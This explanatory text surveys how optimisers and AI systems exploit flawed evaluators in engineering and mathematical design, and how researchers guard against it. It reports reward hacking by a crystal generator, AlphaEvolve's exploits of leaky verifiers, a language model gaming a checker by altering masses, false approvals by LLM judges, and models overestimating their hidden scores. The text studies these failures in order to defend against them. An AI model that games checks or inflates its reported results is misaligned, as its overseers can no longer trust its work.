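When a site has an irregular shape, even checking whether a turbine is inside it takes some work. One method draws a line straight up from the turbine and counts how many times the line crosses the boundary. The turbine is inside if the count is odd and outside if it is even.

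Criado Risco, Valotta Rodrigues and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based wind farm layout optimization with inclusion and exclusion zones*, use a signed distance, which also shows how far the turbine is from the boundary. They describe each zone as a polygon and give every edge an arrow of length 1 that points to the permitted side. If the nearest point of the boundary lies along an edge, the signed distance is

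D = a · n

where a is the vector from one end of the edge to the turbine and n is the arrow. If the nearest point is a corner, D is the distance to that corner, with its sign taken from the average of the two neighbouring arrows. D is positive on the permitted side and negative on the forbidden side, so the rule for every turbine is D ≥ 0.

Suppose the top edge of a square site runs from (0, 1000) to (1000, 1000), in metres, and its arrow points down into the site. A turbine at (200, 950) has a signed distance of +50, and one at (200, 1030) has a signed distance of −30. For an exclusion zone the arrows point outwards, so a turbine 40 metres inside a forbidden area has a signed distance of −40. An example for TOPFARM, the open-source software that includes this method, has a site three kilometres square with a river, a road and a large building as exclusion zones.

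The signed distance tells an optimiser which way to move a misplaced turbine, but the nearest permitted zone may not be the best one. Criado Risco and colleagues tested this with 12 turbines and five separate zones on an imaginary hilly site, using 50 random starting layouts. They compared three approaches:

| Approach | Average annual output (GWh) |
|---|---|
| Enforce the boundaries from the start | 95.55 |
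| Enlarge the zones at first, then shrink them to their true size | 105.3 |
| Choose good permitted positions one at a time, then optimise | 115.17 |

With the boundaries enforced from the start, the search moved the turbines into nearby zones and couldn't move them out. Enlarging the zones allowed time to move them to windier places. Starting from good permitted positions worked best, with 20.5 per cent more output than the first approach.

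These averages cover only 42 of the 50 starting layouts. Criado Risco and colleagues discarded the other eight because at least one approach ended with a layout that broke the rules. In two of those cases, the optimiser finished while the zones were still enlarged. A search that relaxes its limits therefore has to check the final layout against the true ones. *EndoWake* (2026) also checks the final layout, although its method never relaxes the limits. It divides the site into cells, removes those blocked by a coastline or inside an exclusion zone, and then confirms that no turbine in the finished layout stands in a removed cell.

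### Keeping a search where its score is reliable

Limits can also restrict the kinds of design allowed, if the scoring function works well for some kinds and badly for others. In *Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator*, Prakash, Höllmer and colleagues (2026) had to add several such limits while training a model to propose new crystals.

The aim was to find stable compounds. A crystal is stable if its atoms could not reach a lower energy by rearranging into other materials. Researchers measure this with the energy above the hull, E, which compares the crystal's energy with that of the lowest-energy combination of known materials with the same overall composition. A value of zero or less means that no known alternative is more stable. A crystal can therefore look stable simply because nobody has studied the alternatives.

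In each round of training, the model generated four groups of 16 crystals. A machine-learned energy model estimated E for each crystal. Training then made the model more likely to generate crystals that scored above their group's average and less likely to generate those that scored below it. Later versions of the score also rewarded novelty and variety.

At one stage, the stability score was simply −E, so it had no upper limit. The generator moved towards compounds of lithium and oxygen, for which the energy model gave values far below zero. These values came from errors in the energy model and a shortage of listed competitors. Prakash and colleagues fixed this by clipping the score:

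stability score = −min(max(E, 0), 1)

A crystal with E = −3 electronvolts per atom would previously have scored 3 but now scored 0, like any other crystal at or below the hull. The final version also gives the lowest stability score, −1, to any crystal more than 0.1 electronvolts below the hull, because such a value probably indicates an error.

After the clipping, the generator drifted towards other compositions with few listed competitors, where it is easy to get close to zero. Prakash and colleagues tried a general penalty for choosing elements differently from the original model, but the share of crystals containing fluorine still rose from 12 to 60 per cent. When they withheld credit from any crystal with fewer than 12 known materials to compare it with, the share fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Like the check on the Reynolds number in the 1967 condenser design, this limit tests whether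 the calculation applies.

But withholding credit created another exploit. Training made crystals that scored below average less likely, but it ignored those with too few competitors, so the generator's output shifted towards the ignored crystals, from 19 to 58 per cent. Almost all of the growth came from crystals of a single element, such as magnesium atoms packed in an unusual pattern. The benchmark counted these as discoveries because no known structure matched the packing, but they are not useful new materials.

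Prakash and colleagues fixed this by giving every single-element crystal a stability score of −1. They also tried giving −1 to every crystal with too few competitors. The table shows how many of 2,500 generated crystals passed the benchmark, which required them to be new, distinct from one another and within 0.1 electronvolts per atom of the hull. The last column is calculated from the percentages they report.

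| Version | Passed | Single-element crystals among them | Passed with at least 12 known competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 336 (13.4%) | 7 | about 263 |
| Trained, all crystals with few competitors ignored | 939 (37.6%) | 502 | about 344 |
| Trained, single-element crystals penalised | 1,138 (45.5%) | 4 | about 871 |
| Trained, all crystals with few competitors penalised | 841 (33.6%) | 1 | about 811 |

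Without the penalty, training almost tripled the benchmark score but increased the number of compounds (crystals of more than one element) by only a third, from 329 to 437. With the penalty, the number of compounds rose to 1,134. The exploit had therefore diverted effort from finding compounds.

Penalising every crystal with few competitors also eliminated the exploit, but 297 fewer crystals passed than with the narrower rule. Only about 60 of those 297 had enough competitors for a reliable comparison, so most of the narrower rule's apparent advantage comes from crystals whose stability is uncertain.

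Prakash and colleagues also recalculated some of the energies with density functional theory, a slower method based on quantum mechanics. This led to the same conclusion as the energy model for 20 of 22 crystals from the final generator that had enough competitors. The recalculation can't resolve the cases with few competitors, because its list of known materials has the same gaps.

The benchmark also counts new crystals that are fully stable, not just close to the hull. There were 8 before training and 7 after, even though the final generator proposed many more nearly stable compounds.

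## Checks made only at sample points

A flat triangular panel is inside a box if its three corners are, but most rules can't be checked this way. They have to hold at every point on a surface or at every moment of a motion, and a program that tests only some of those points or moments can pass a design that breaks the rule between them.

Suppose a search has to find a function f, for x between 0 and 1, that never goes below zero and has the lowest possible average. The evaluator tests f at eleven points: 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The search proposes

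f(x) = 1 − c · sin²(10πx)

and can choose the number c. The sine is zero at all eleven points, so f is 1 there and passes the test whatever c is. Halfway between neighbouring points, f falls to 1 − c.

| c | f at the test points | Lowest value of f | Average of f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1 | −4 | −1.5 |
| 100 | 1 | −99 | −49 |

The best valid choice is c = 1, but the search can keep improving its score by increasing c. Testing the midpoints as well would catch this function, but the search could then switch to sin²(20πx), which is zero at all 21 points. Few functions that people write for other purposes dip only between the test points, but a search finds functions that do because they score better. The scraps of cloth that shaded only the café's 100 sample points resulted from the same weakness, and the slivers in the solar search may have too.

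### AlphaEvolve's leaky verifiers

Georgiev and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve 67 mathematical problems and reported a "cheating phenomenon" in which it exploited flaws in the set-up instead of finding genuine solutions. One cause was what they call a leaky verifier, such as code that checks for positivity at a limited number of points when the problem requires it everywhere. Terence Tao, one of the four researchers, wrote in a November 2025 blog post, *math discovery at scale*, that AlphaEvolve was "extremely good at locating 'exploits'" in their verification code. For example, it used degenerate solutions or exploited scoring that was too forgiving of approximate ones.

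The first problem tried with AlphaEvolve was to find a function that overlaps strongly with a copy of itself, however far the copy shifts within a given range. The score was the smallest overlap divided by the square of the area under the function, and mathematicians had proved that it can't exceed 0.411. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and it always ended up with a highly irregular one that scored above this limit by exploiting the numerical integration.

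Numerical integration estimates an area from the function's values at sample points. A spike 100 units high and 0.001 wide has an area of 0.1. If the sample points are 0.1 apart and one falls on the spike, a simple method treats the spike as 0.1 wide and returns an area of 10.

Georgiev and colleagues say they would now restrict the search to step functions, which are constant over intervals of equal width. A finite check can be exact for these functions because, as the copy shifts, the overlap changes linearly between multiples of the step width. Its smallest value must therefore be at one of those multiples or at an end of the range. They didn't go back to the first problem, but this approach beat the earlier records on several related ones. On one of them it raised a lower bound to 0.961, compared with 0.9016 for the best rival method. A drawback is that the function needed 50,000 steps.

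They also tried more cautious and more exact scoring on other problems. One problem concerned the last point at which a function changes sign. A curve can touch zero without crossing it, and rounding error can make it hard to tell a touch from a shallow dip. They experimented with a fast verifier that used ordinary floating-point arithmetic but could accept invalid solutions, and a slower, more reliable one that used rational arithmetic, which stores fractions exactly. For a related sphere-packing problem, they had to use extended precision and rational arithmetic.

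Another problem was to arrange points so that no group of a given size forms a convex polygon. When three points are almost in line, rounding error can change whether a polygon is judged convex. Georgiev and colleagues therefore rejected any arrangement in which two points were too close together or three points formed too small a triangle. This excludes some valid arrangements but makes the check more reliable for the rest.

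Leaks also came from sources other than sampling. In a guessing game, AlphaEvolve's programs could send questions to a cheap language model that had been given a hidden function. The best programs worded their questions so that the model's reply revealed the function. The researchers stopped this leak by restricting the model's replies to "yes" or "no", but its answers were still often wrong.

### Moving a sofa through a three-dimensional corridor

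Georgiev and colleagues describe these exploits but do not measure them. *New certified lower bounds for the moving sofa problem* (Tang, 2026) studies one of their problems and measures both the exploits and the safeguards. The original problem, which dates from 1966, is to find the largest flat shape that can get round a right-angled corner in a corridor of width 1. Tang looked for the body with the greatest volume that can pass through a three-dimensional corridor, one unit wide and one unit high, which turns sideways, runs straight for four units and then turns upwards.

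The search designs a motion instead of a body. The motion is a list of poses, each with three coordinates for position and three angles for orientation. The evaluator takes a solid block four units long that fills the corridor's entrance, moves it through the poses and removes every part that is outside the corridor in any pose. What remains is the body, and its volume is the score.

Checking a pose can only remove material. If the evaluator checks too few poses, it removes too little and overstates the volume, so the optimiser can raise its score by leaving unchecked the parts of the motion that would remove more material.

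Tang searched with a fast evaluator that divides the block into small cells and keeps a cell if its centre is inside the corridor at every listed pose. It ignores the rest of the cell and everything that happens between poses. For the final results, Tang used the slower evaluator that Georgiev and colleagues had published, without modifying it. It works as follows:

1. It adds poses until neighbouring ones differ by at most 0.005 units in position and 0.05 degrees in each angle. Tang's motions then have more than 7,000 poses.
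2. It splits each step into one movement along each of the three axes, followed by a rotation.
3. It tracks a grid of points in the block through all these movements and discards any point that leaves the corridor.
4. It counts a small cube only if the cube's eight corners and the layer of grid points around them, 64 points in all, survive.

Tang proves that the third step is exact, even though it tests only a few positions. Any line parallel to an axis meets this corridor in one unbroken stretch, so a point that starts and ends a straight movement inside the corridor stays inside throughout. For a rotation, the program puts a box around the point's curved path and tests the box's eight corners. If all eight are in the corridor, so is the whole box. The proof would fail for a U-shaped corridor, where a straight line can leave the corridor and re-enter it.

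Nobody has proved that the fourth step is sound. Near the corridor's inner edges, part of a rotated cube could stick out of the corridor between grid points that are all inside it. Tang argues that this affects every result from the evaluator equally, so comparisons between motions still hold. That is plausible, because the searches optimised a different score, which did not directly reward exploiting this step. But the error could be larger for one body than for another.

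The problem also requires a connected body, but the published evaluator counts all the surviving cubes without testing whether they are joined. It would count two loose pieces as one body if both fit through the corridor. The evaluator reports only the number of cubes, so Tang rebuilt the bodies for five motions, each with cells 0.01 and 0.005 wide. In all ten cases the cells were joined face to face in a single piece, which stayed connected after Tang removed its outer layer of cells. The published volumes come from finer grids of 0.002 and 0.001, which Tang couldn't check this way. A break that appears only on those grids seems unlikely, but it would reduce the result to the volume of the largest piece.

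### Three exploits and their safeguards

Tang began with a hand-built motion that delays the body's 90-degree twist until the second corner, where the corridor opens upwards. CMA-ES, the optimiser that Vermetten and colleagues tested, improved this motion. A gradient method, which calculates how a small change in each pose would affect the volume, then refined the result.

The gradient method needs a score that changes smoothly, so cells close to the corridor's walls counted as partly inside. With too much smoothing, 43 per cent of the body's cells were counted this way, and the smoothed volume tended to rise as the real volume fell, with a rank correlation of −0.94. Less smoothing reduced the share to 6.6 per cent and raised the correlation to at least 0.93. The gradient method still found three ways to raise its score without improving the body.

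The first exploit used an outdated interpolation. Tang's program stored 512 control poses and filled the gaps between them with extra poses. It calculated how many each gap needed only once, at the start of the run. The optimiser then moved the control poses about 30 per cent further apart, which left the extra poses too sparse to catch every collision with the walls. The reported volume rose to 1.890, but when Tang recalculated the extra poses for the finished motion, the volume was only 1.841. The hand-built motion scores about 1.88 on similar settings, so the optimiser had made the motion worse.

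As a safeguard, Tang recalculated the extra poses every 25 iterations or 45 minutes. In the final run, the gap between the reported and recalculated volumes averaged about 0.00003 and never exceeded 0.0001. That run also penalised stretching, so these figures measure the combined effect of both safeguards.

The penalty was needed because stretching the control poses made the first exploit possible, but the penalty was hard to design. The obvious measure of stretching, the number of poses the motion would need after recalculation, is a whole number, so like a count of loose pieces in a layout, it has no useful gradient for a gradient method to follow.

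Removing the rounding from the count let a large increase go undetected. Many gaps were already between 92 and 99.7 per cent of the permitted length, so a 10 per cent stretch pushed them over the limit and each then needed an extra pose. The true count rose by 46.7 per cent, but the smooth version rose by only 4.2 per cent, below the 5 per cent alarm level. Tang instead used a curve that rises steeply wherever the true count jumps, and added a separate penalty on any gap approaching the limit. The program still reported the exact count, which grew by 2 per cent in the final run, compared with 30.5 per cent in the run that exploited the stale interpolation.

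The third exploit relied on the size of the cells. With cells 0.01 wide, a bar that runs from 0.0049 to 0.9951 contains the centres of 100 cells, so the program gives its length as 1.00 instead of 0.9902. With cells half as wide, the program gives 0.99. An optimiser can gain by placing a body's surface so that it just encloses as many cell centres as possible.

After Tang had dealt with the first two exploits, the volume appeared to rise by 0.0040 in a trial with cells 0.01 wide. On a grid twice as fine, the gain was only 0.0005, which is 87 per cent smaller. Tang then ran the search with cells 0.005 wide and checked the result once with cells 0.0025 wide. This time 64.9 per cent of the gain remained.

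The table shows two gains under successively stricter checks. The last two columns come from the published evaluator, and the others come from the fast one.

| Improvement | Cells 0.01 | Cells 0.005 | Cells 0.0025 | Published, grid 0.002 | Published, grid 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES over the hand-built motion | +0.0138 (used in search) | +0.0033 | not given | +0.0031 | +0.0027 |
| Gradient method over CMA-ES | −0.0098 | +0.0085 (used in search) | +0.0055 | +0.0045 | +0.0040 |

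Both gains are largest on the grid that the search used. For the gradient method, less than half of the apparent gain remained in the strictest test. Some of that loss may reflect differences between the two evaluators, but the audit at 0.0025 didn't reveal all of it. The last two motions were also in the wrong order on the coarse grid, so the best motion would have lost if Tang had judged them with cells 0.01 wide.

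That motion has a volume of 1.8558 on the published evaluator's finest grid. On the 0.002 grid, its volume is 1.8355, compared with 1.8179 for AlphaEvolve's motion, which Tang also tested on that grid. The improvement is real by the evaluator's rules, but much smaller than the 0.049 that the first exploit added to the score.

### Finer grids and independent grids

A finer grid is the simplest remedy but also the weakest. In three dimensions, halving the width of the cells multiplies their number by eight. On a powerful graphics processor, the published evaluator took 27 minutes with a grid spacing of 0.002 and 3.4 hours with a spacing of 0.001. Tang estimates that a spacing of 0.0005 would take about 30 hours. These times are too long for a search that scores thousands of candidates.

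A finer grid helps only if something limits how quickly a design can change between the points. In the sine function example, the search can always choose faster waves, with dips as deep as before. A physical constraint can provide that limit. For example, a minimum panel width would do so if it were several times the distance between the simulator's rays.

Searching on one grid and re-scoring only the best designs on another usually takes less computation. Myers and colleagues did this with their final solar designs. Georgiev and colleagues did something similar for a problem about the size of a polynomial on a circle, testing the finished polynomials at more points than the search had used. For another problem, they compared the areas from a geometry program with estimates from dense sampling. Comparing two methods can also catch mistakes unrelated to the spacing of the points.

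Re-scoring finds false gains but doesn't stop the search from moving toward them. If most improvements in the coarse score are false, choosing the best result on a finer grid only picks out real improvements that the search found by accident. In one run, Tang therefore used the finer grid to guide the search as well. CMA-ES generated 32 motions at a time and scored them all on the coarse grid, then re-scored the best eight with cells half as wide and more poses. Their ranking in the second test determined how much each influenced the next generation.

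Each detailed score took about 60 times as long as a quick one, but testing only eight motions cut the time per generation to about a quarter of what testing all 32 would take. Halving the cell width reduced the score of the previous CMA-ES result by 0.0113, that of the new result by 0.0069 (39 per cent less), and that of the hand-built motion by only 0.0007. The published evaluator also gave the new result a volume 0.0030 higher. The search could still exploit the second grid, because that grid now influenced which motions it kept, so a final audit needs a grid that the search has not used.

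### Conservative bounds

A conservative check can err only by rejecting a valid design. For the function f that must not go below zero, the programmer can require a safety margin at each test point. If f changes by at most L for each unit of x, and the test points are a distance h apart, then every x is within h/2 of a test point, and f can be at most Lh/2 lower there than at that test point. Any function that is at least Lh/2 at every test point is therefore non-negative everywhere.

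The steepest slope of 1 − c · sin²(10πx) is 10πc, or about 31.4c. This gives the following limits on c, which should ideally be exactly 1:

| Distance between points | Largest c that passes the plain test | Largest c that passes with the margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | No limit | 0.64 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.86 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.98 |

If L is correct, the margin rejects every function that goes below zero, but it also rejects some valid ones, especially when the points are far apart. If the programmer assumes that L is 2 but the search can propose steeper functions, a function can again pass the check while going below zero between points. The code must calculate L for each proposal or reject functions that are too steep.

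The published sofa evaluator is conservative in most respects, because a point must stay inside the corridor throughout each movement and a cube counts only if the points around it also pass this test. Coarser settings therefore tend to lower the computed volume. For AlphaEvolve's motion, the evaluator gives 1.8179 with a grid of 0.002 and 1.7595 with a grid of 0.005. Larger steps between poses, of up to 0.05 units and 1 degree, lower the 0.002 result to 1.7701. An optimiser that could choose these settings would have a reason to make them finer.

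The evaluator has a bug that can make a search discard a good motion but can't make a bad one look good. If a step contains no rotation, the program divides zero by zero and reports a total volume of zero. Tang avoided this by adding rotations of less than 0.05 degrees to three steps of the hand-built motion.

Caution can also make an evaluator rank motions incorrectly. The fast evaluator gives the best body a volume of about 1.888, which is 0.03 more than the published evaluator gives on its finest grid. Tang attributes the difference to the published evaluator's caution. The difference is larger than the 0.018 by which Tang's best motion beats AlphaEvolve's, so a better motion could score lower than a worse one if the evaluator happened to remove more from its body.

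### Exact and interval arithmetic

Exact arithmetic eliminates rounding error but leaves the gaps between sample points unchecked. The sine function would still equal 1 at all eleven points even if a computer calculated it exactly. Rounding also mattered very little in Tang's searches, where changing a memory setting altered the volume of one body by three cells out of about 15 million.

Exact arithmetic is more useful when a rule depends on equality. One of AlphaEvolve's problems was to place points and lines so that as many points as possible lie exactly on lines. Floating-point arithmetic can't reliably establish whether a point is exactly on a line, so Georgiev and colleagues allowed only points with whole-number coordinates and lines whose slopes and intercepts were fractions. This made the test exact, but the search could no longer reach arrangements that don't fit on such a grid.

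Interval arithmetic can deal with both rounding and the gaps between sample points. It replaces each number with a range certain to contain it and rounds the ends of the range outwards. To test the sine function, a program can enter the whole range from 0 to 0.1 as x. The squared sine must be between 0 and 1, so f must be between 1 − c and 1. If c is no more than 1, this proves that f is non-negative throughout the range.

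The ranges can become much too wide. If x is between 0 and 1, a simple program calculates x − x as a range from −1 to 1, although the answer is always zero. The usual solution is to divide the problem into smaller ranges, but their number grows quickly when a design has many dimensions. For a problem about spreading points evenly over a sphere, Georgiev and colleagues accepted arrangements with an error below 0.00000001. They suggest using Arb, a library for this kind of arithmetic, to prove that an exact solution lies nearby, but they left that for later work.

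A search can run in ordinary arithmetic and leave the rigorous calculation until the end. Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026) did this in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* for the exponent ω, which describes how the work of multiplying two large square matrices grows with their size. Under an earlier theorem, any numbers that satisfy certain constraints prove an upper limit on ω. Their search adjusted about 7 million numbers and lowered the limit from 2.371339 to 2.371177. The improvement was only 0.00016, so a small numerical error in the constraints could have made the result invalid.

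Dupont and colleagues therefore rounded the search's solution to fractions and recalculated everything exactly. Logarithms generally can't be written as fractions, so they replaced each one with a slightly higher or lower fraction, whichever made the constraints harder to satisfy. The constraints also include the maximum of a quantity over infinitely many probability distributions. Testing a sample of distributions could have missed the maximum, so they used an upper bound they had proved. If the constraints hold with these less favourable values, they also hold with the true ones. This takes more mathematical work than a finer grid, because someone has to establish for each approximation whether a higher or lower value is safe.

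## Certificates and hidden tests

Exact arithmetic doesn't help if the program that proposes a design also supplies the numbers used to check it. In Oved and colleagues' experiments, programs made their data-routing plans look cheap by submitting false data about the network. One remedy is to control which quantities the model or optimiser proposing the designs can write. Another is to test the finished design under conditions that the search never used.

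### Who supplies the numbers

Vyas and Stoev (2026), in *Structural Certification for Reliable Physical Design with Language Models*, present PHACT, a system in which a language model proposes designs and ordinary code, called the engine, decides whether to certify them. They built engines for drone rotors, DNA strands, pairs of orbiting black holes, electrical filters and drug particles. PHACT divides the quantities in each problem into three kinds:

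- **Bound inputs** are fixed by the goal. The model can read them but not change them.
- **Free design variables** are the model's to choose.
- **Derived quantities** come from the engine, which computes them from the other two kinds. The model can't write them.

Suppose the goal is an electrical filter with a cutoff frequency of 1,000 hertz, using a 100-nanofarad capacitor. The capacitance C is bound, the resistance R is free, and the engine derives the cutoff frequency as 1/(2πRC). If the model proposes 2,000 ohms, the engine computes 796 hertz, rejects the design and reports that 1,592 ohms would work. The model can then resubmit with that value.

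The engine returns one of three verdicts. "Certified" means that the design satisfies all the equations and limits, "impossible" means that several different attempts failed for the same physical reason, and "unknown" means that the goal lies outside what the engine can calculate. An "impossible" verdict is weaker than a certificate, because a few failed attempts don't prove that every other design would fail.

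The black-hole engine shows what goes wrong without bound inputs. As two black holes spiral together, their gravitational waves rise in frequency at a rate that depends on a combination of their masses called the chirp mass:

M = (m₁m₂)^(3/5) / (m₁ + m₂)^(1/5)

For masses of 36 and 29 times the sun's, the chirp mass is 64.7 / 2.30 = 28.1 solar masses. One of Vyas and Stoev's test goals is to verify that the chirp mass is 50 for those same two masses, which the system should refuse to do.

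In the simpler kind of checker, the model submits the two masses along with the chirp mass it claims for them, and the checker tests whether the three numbers agree. The model can then get a certificate by changing a mass:

| Source of the masses | Masses | Computed chirp mass | Result for a goal of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, unchanged | 36 and 29 | 28.1 | Rejected |
| Model, one mass changed | 36 and 96 | 50.0 | Falsely certified |
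| Engine, read from the goal | 36 and 29 | 28.1 | Rejected |

The calculation in the middle row is correct, but it describes a different pair of black holes. The instruction not to change the masses appears only in the prompt, which the checker does not receive. PHACT's engine takes the masses from the goal, so the model cannot submit 96.

### False certificates in the trials

Vyas and Stoev tested both kinds of checker on goals that no design could meet. They ran three black-hole goals five times each under several conditions, then ran 25 impossible goals from all five fields once with each of two language models. In one condition they restored an old bug that made the engine issue a certificate as soon as any intermediate check passed. The table counts false certificates.

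| Test | Model supplies the tested value | Engine derives it |
|---|---|---|
| Black holes, least random output | 10 of 15 | not run |
| Black holes, more random output | 6 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Black holes, faulty engine | 3 of 15 | 0 of 15, in each of two versions |
| All five fields, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| All five fields, Llama 3.3 70B | 1 of 25 | 0 of 25 |

In the black-hole trials, the model obtained 19 false certificates in 45 attempts when it supplied the value being tested, and none in 45 when the engine derived that value. In one of the faulty-engine versions, the model could still call the older checker. Excluding that version and adding the five-field tests leaves 80 trials in which the derived check was the only one available, and none of them produced a false certificate.

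The 90 black-hole trials use only three goals, so the samples are smaller than they look. Vyas and Stoev report that repeated runs at the least random setting made identical calls to the engine. The 10 false certificates in the top row could therefore come from two goals that each failed five times. It is unclear why the faulty engine issued fewer false certificates than the working one.

The main reason to derive the value is that the model can't get a certificate by changing the masses or the chirp mass if it has no way to write them. The trials behind these counts test whether the code enforces this, and more trials with more varied goals would be more likely to uncover a bug.

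PHACT also produced more valid designs. Gemini 2.5 Flash met 26 of 50 achievable goals on its own and 44 with the engine. Of the six failures with the engine, three runs stopped without a verdict, two timed out, and in one the model wrongly declared the goal impossible. Llama 3.3 70B improved from 26 to 33. The improvement is probably because the engine reports which rule a design broke and by how much, and the model can then try again.

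The baseline is a language model working alone, which is a low standard for some of these problems. Vyas and Stoev found that a short program with no language model solved all 14 filter and black-hole targets they gave it. They suggest that the language model is more useful for interpreting requests in ordinary language and for problems with no direct solution.

They also tested whether permission to refuse would be enough. On the 25 impossible goals, Gemini without the engine gave 7 answers the engine would have accepted. When the prompt allowed it to answer "impossible", the number fell to 2, but the model also refused 4 goals it could have met.

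Vyas and Stoev work for Heysuvi Labs, the company that paid for the study and offers a product based on PHACT. They wrote the goals as well as the engines, so nobody has yet tested the system on problems from outside the company.

A certificate is only as reliable as the engine's equations. For example, the drug-particle engine uses a standard theory to predict whether particles in a liquid will clump together. This theory leaves out forces from the layers of water around the particles, so a certified formulation may still fail in the laboratory.

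The solar-panel search already had roughly the division that PHACT requires. The sunlight was fixed, the language model's programs chose the coordinates, and the simulator derived the energy. The programs could not write down a high energy themselves, but the simulator would still have certified floating panels because its equations did not include gravity. A certificate from the connectivity check would be similarly limited, because the check would pass an overhanging arm that a force-balance test rejects.

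The programmer also has to include every constraint that the goal sets in the contract between model and engine. If the goal is to cover one roof but the contract leaves out the roof's edges, the engine will certify panels on the neighbouring property.

### Replacing the engine with a language model

Some systems let a language model approve designs. *Vibe Building* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measured how much difference this makes in designing building frames. In its system, PE-Loop, a language model can make changes from a fixed list, such as adding a wall or a structural core or changing the grade of concrete. A conventional search then looks for the narrowest columns that work, from 45 sizes between 0.3 and 2.5 metres. Only a physics engine can accept the result.

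For each rule in the building code, the engine calculates a margin. For an upper limit, this is

margin = (limit − calculated value) / limit

If a building is allowed to sway by up to 20 millimetres and the design sways by 15, the margin is 0.25. If the design sways by 22, the margin is −0.1. The engine accepts a design only if none of its margins is negative.

Jiang and colleagues then replaced the engine with a language-model judge, which saw the design and the limits in the code but no simulation results. It accepted 49.44 per cent of the designs, but only 20.56 per cent satisfied the engine, so 58.43 per cent of its acceptances were false. A stronger judge did about as badly, with 56.94 per cent of its acceptances false. The false acceptances also harmed the search, because a design got no further repairs once the judge had approved it.

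This experiment changed both the decision-maker and the information it used. A judge that could read the engine's margins would probably have made fewer mistakes. The comparison also favours the engine because Jiang and colleagues used its verdict as the correct answer, so it could not make a false acceptance by their measure.

### Choosing what the hidden test changes

A hidden test helps only if it changes something that the flawed design depends on. In the café example, the score counts how many of 100 sample points are in shade. Suppose the cloth hangs three metres up, and the café tests three designs under new conditions:

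| Test | Full sheet on posts | Full sheet without posts | 100 loose scraps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: sun overhead | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Hidden: sun at 45 degrees | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Hidden: sample points moved 20 cm | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Moving the sample points exposes the scraps, for the same reason that an audit on a new grid exposed false gains in the sofa search. Moving the sun doesn't, because it shifts every shadow by exactly three metres and most land on other sample points. Neither test detects the missing posts, because the simulator still has no gravity.

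PE-Loop designed each building using the wind and earthquake loads prescribed by the building code. For the hidden tests, Jiang and colleagues changed the loads and had the engine calculate how the finished building would move over time in a recorded earthquake and in a varying wind. A further rule required the clear span between columns to be at least four times the beam's depth. The results below are for 390 designs made with the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

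| Test | Designs that passed |
|---|---|
| All the rules used during the search | 91.28% |
| Hidden wind test | 70.00% |
| Hidden earthquake test | 60.77% |
| Beam proportions | 46.41% |
| Everything | 35.64% |

This can happen even if the engine has no flaw. PE-Loop searches for the narrowest columns that pass, so its designs tend to have little strength or stiffness to spare, and a slightly harsher load can put them over a limit. A comparison on 59 easier buildings fits this explanation. PE-Loop and a search without a language model met the original rules equally often, but PE-Loop used 5.66 per cent more concrete. About 72 per cent of PE-Loop's designs passed the hidden wind test, compared with 19 to 31 per cent for the other search.

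The failures in beam proportions have a more specific cause. PE-Loop tries wider columns before it tries adding walls, and wider columns shorten the clear span between them. If columns one metre wide stand eight metres apart, centre to centre, the clear span is seven metres and a beam 1.5 metres deep meets the rule. With columns 2.5 metres wide, the clear span falls to 5.5 metres and the same beam breaks the rule.

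When Jiang and colleagues applied this rule during the search, the share of designs that passed the other search rules fell from 91.28 to 61.54 per cent, because some had relied on columns that were too wide. But the share that passed everything rose from 35.64 to 45.38 per cent, and the designs used about a tenth less concrete. Moving a hidden test into the search can therefore improve the designs, but the test then no longer provides independent evidence about them.

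The wind and earthquake tests aren't fully independent of the search either. Jiang and colleagues point out that the tests use the same physical model of the building as the search. If that model makes a joint too stiff, a design that relies on the joint will score too well in both the search and the hidden tests.

### Hidden buildings and hidden flights

*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026), a set of engineering tasks from the company Mercor, measured how much worse designs do on hidden cases. Fourteen AI models worked on 26 tasks, with eight attempts per task and 4 to 18 hours per attempt. A model could test its work on the provided cases or with tools supplied for the task. A separate program then froze the submission and scored it on hidden cases. A score of 0 represents the solution the model started with, and 100 is an estimate of the best achievable result.

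One task is to improve a program that chooses the sizes of beams and columns in concrete buildings. The hidden cases are ten buildings of 6 to 20 storeys, with different shapes, materials, uses and exposure to wind. A design earns points for low cost only if it passes the structural checks.

Another task is to design an electric aircraft. The model gets a working design to start from, a catalogue of parts, the autopilot's code and twelve test flights. It can't run the simulator that produces the final score. That simulator flies the submitted aircraft 34 times on three kinds of mission, varying the wind, how accurately the aircraft was built and how its mechanisms behave. Only one of 112 attempts reached the top score.

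Cole and colleagues later used the same formula to score the submissions on the provided cases too. On the 21 tasks where they could do this, the average score was 18 points lower on the hidden cases than on the provided ones. The table shows the five physical-engineering tasks, three of which involve writing programs that reconstruct machine parts from drawings or scans.

| Task | Provided cases | Hidden cases | Drop | Hidden score of the attempt that did best on provided cases |
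|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete buildings | 27.9 | 24.8 | 3.1 | 36.5 |
| Aircraft | 42.3 | 29.1 | 13.2 | 50.1 |
| Parts from drawings | 40.8 | 21.5 | 19.3 | 24.9 |
| Parts from drawings, with variants | 48.8 | 29.6 | 19.2 | 43.2 |
| Parts from scans | 36.3 | 26.0 | 10.3 | 28.1 |
| Average of these five | 39.2 | 26.2 | 13.0 | 36.6 |
| Average of all 21 | 43.4 | 25.8 | 17.6 | 32.2 |

The provided cases were still useful for choosing between attempts. Picking the aircraft that did best on them raised the average hidden score from 29.1 to 50.1, close to the 54.4 that a perfect choice would have achieved. The gain was slightly smaller but still large when Cole and colleagues tested the aircraft on 170 new flights.

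When Cole and colleagues asked the models to estimate their hidden scores, the estimates were 21 points too high on average. In an experiment on the concrete task and a software task, two models had another hour to improve finished work, and in half of the runs they were told to test every change on the provided cases. This instruction made no measurable difference to the hidden scores. In 80 of the 92 runs that made the work worse, the score on the provided cases stayed level or went up.

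### Overfitting and deliberate exploits

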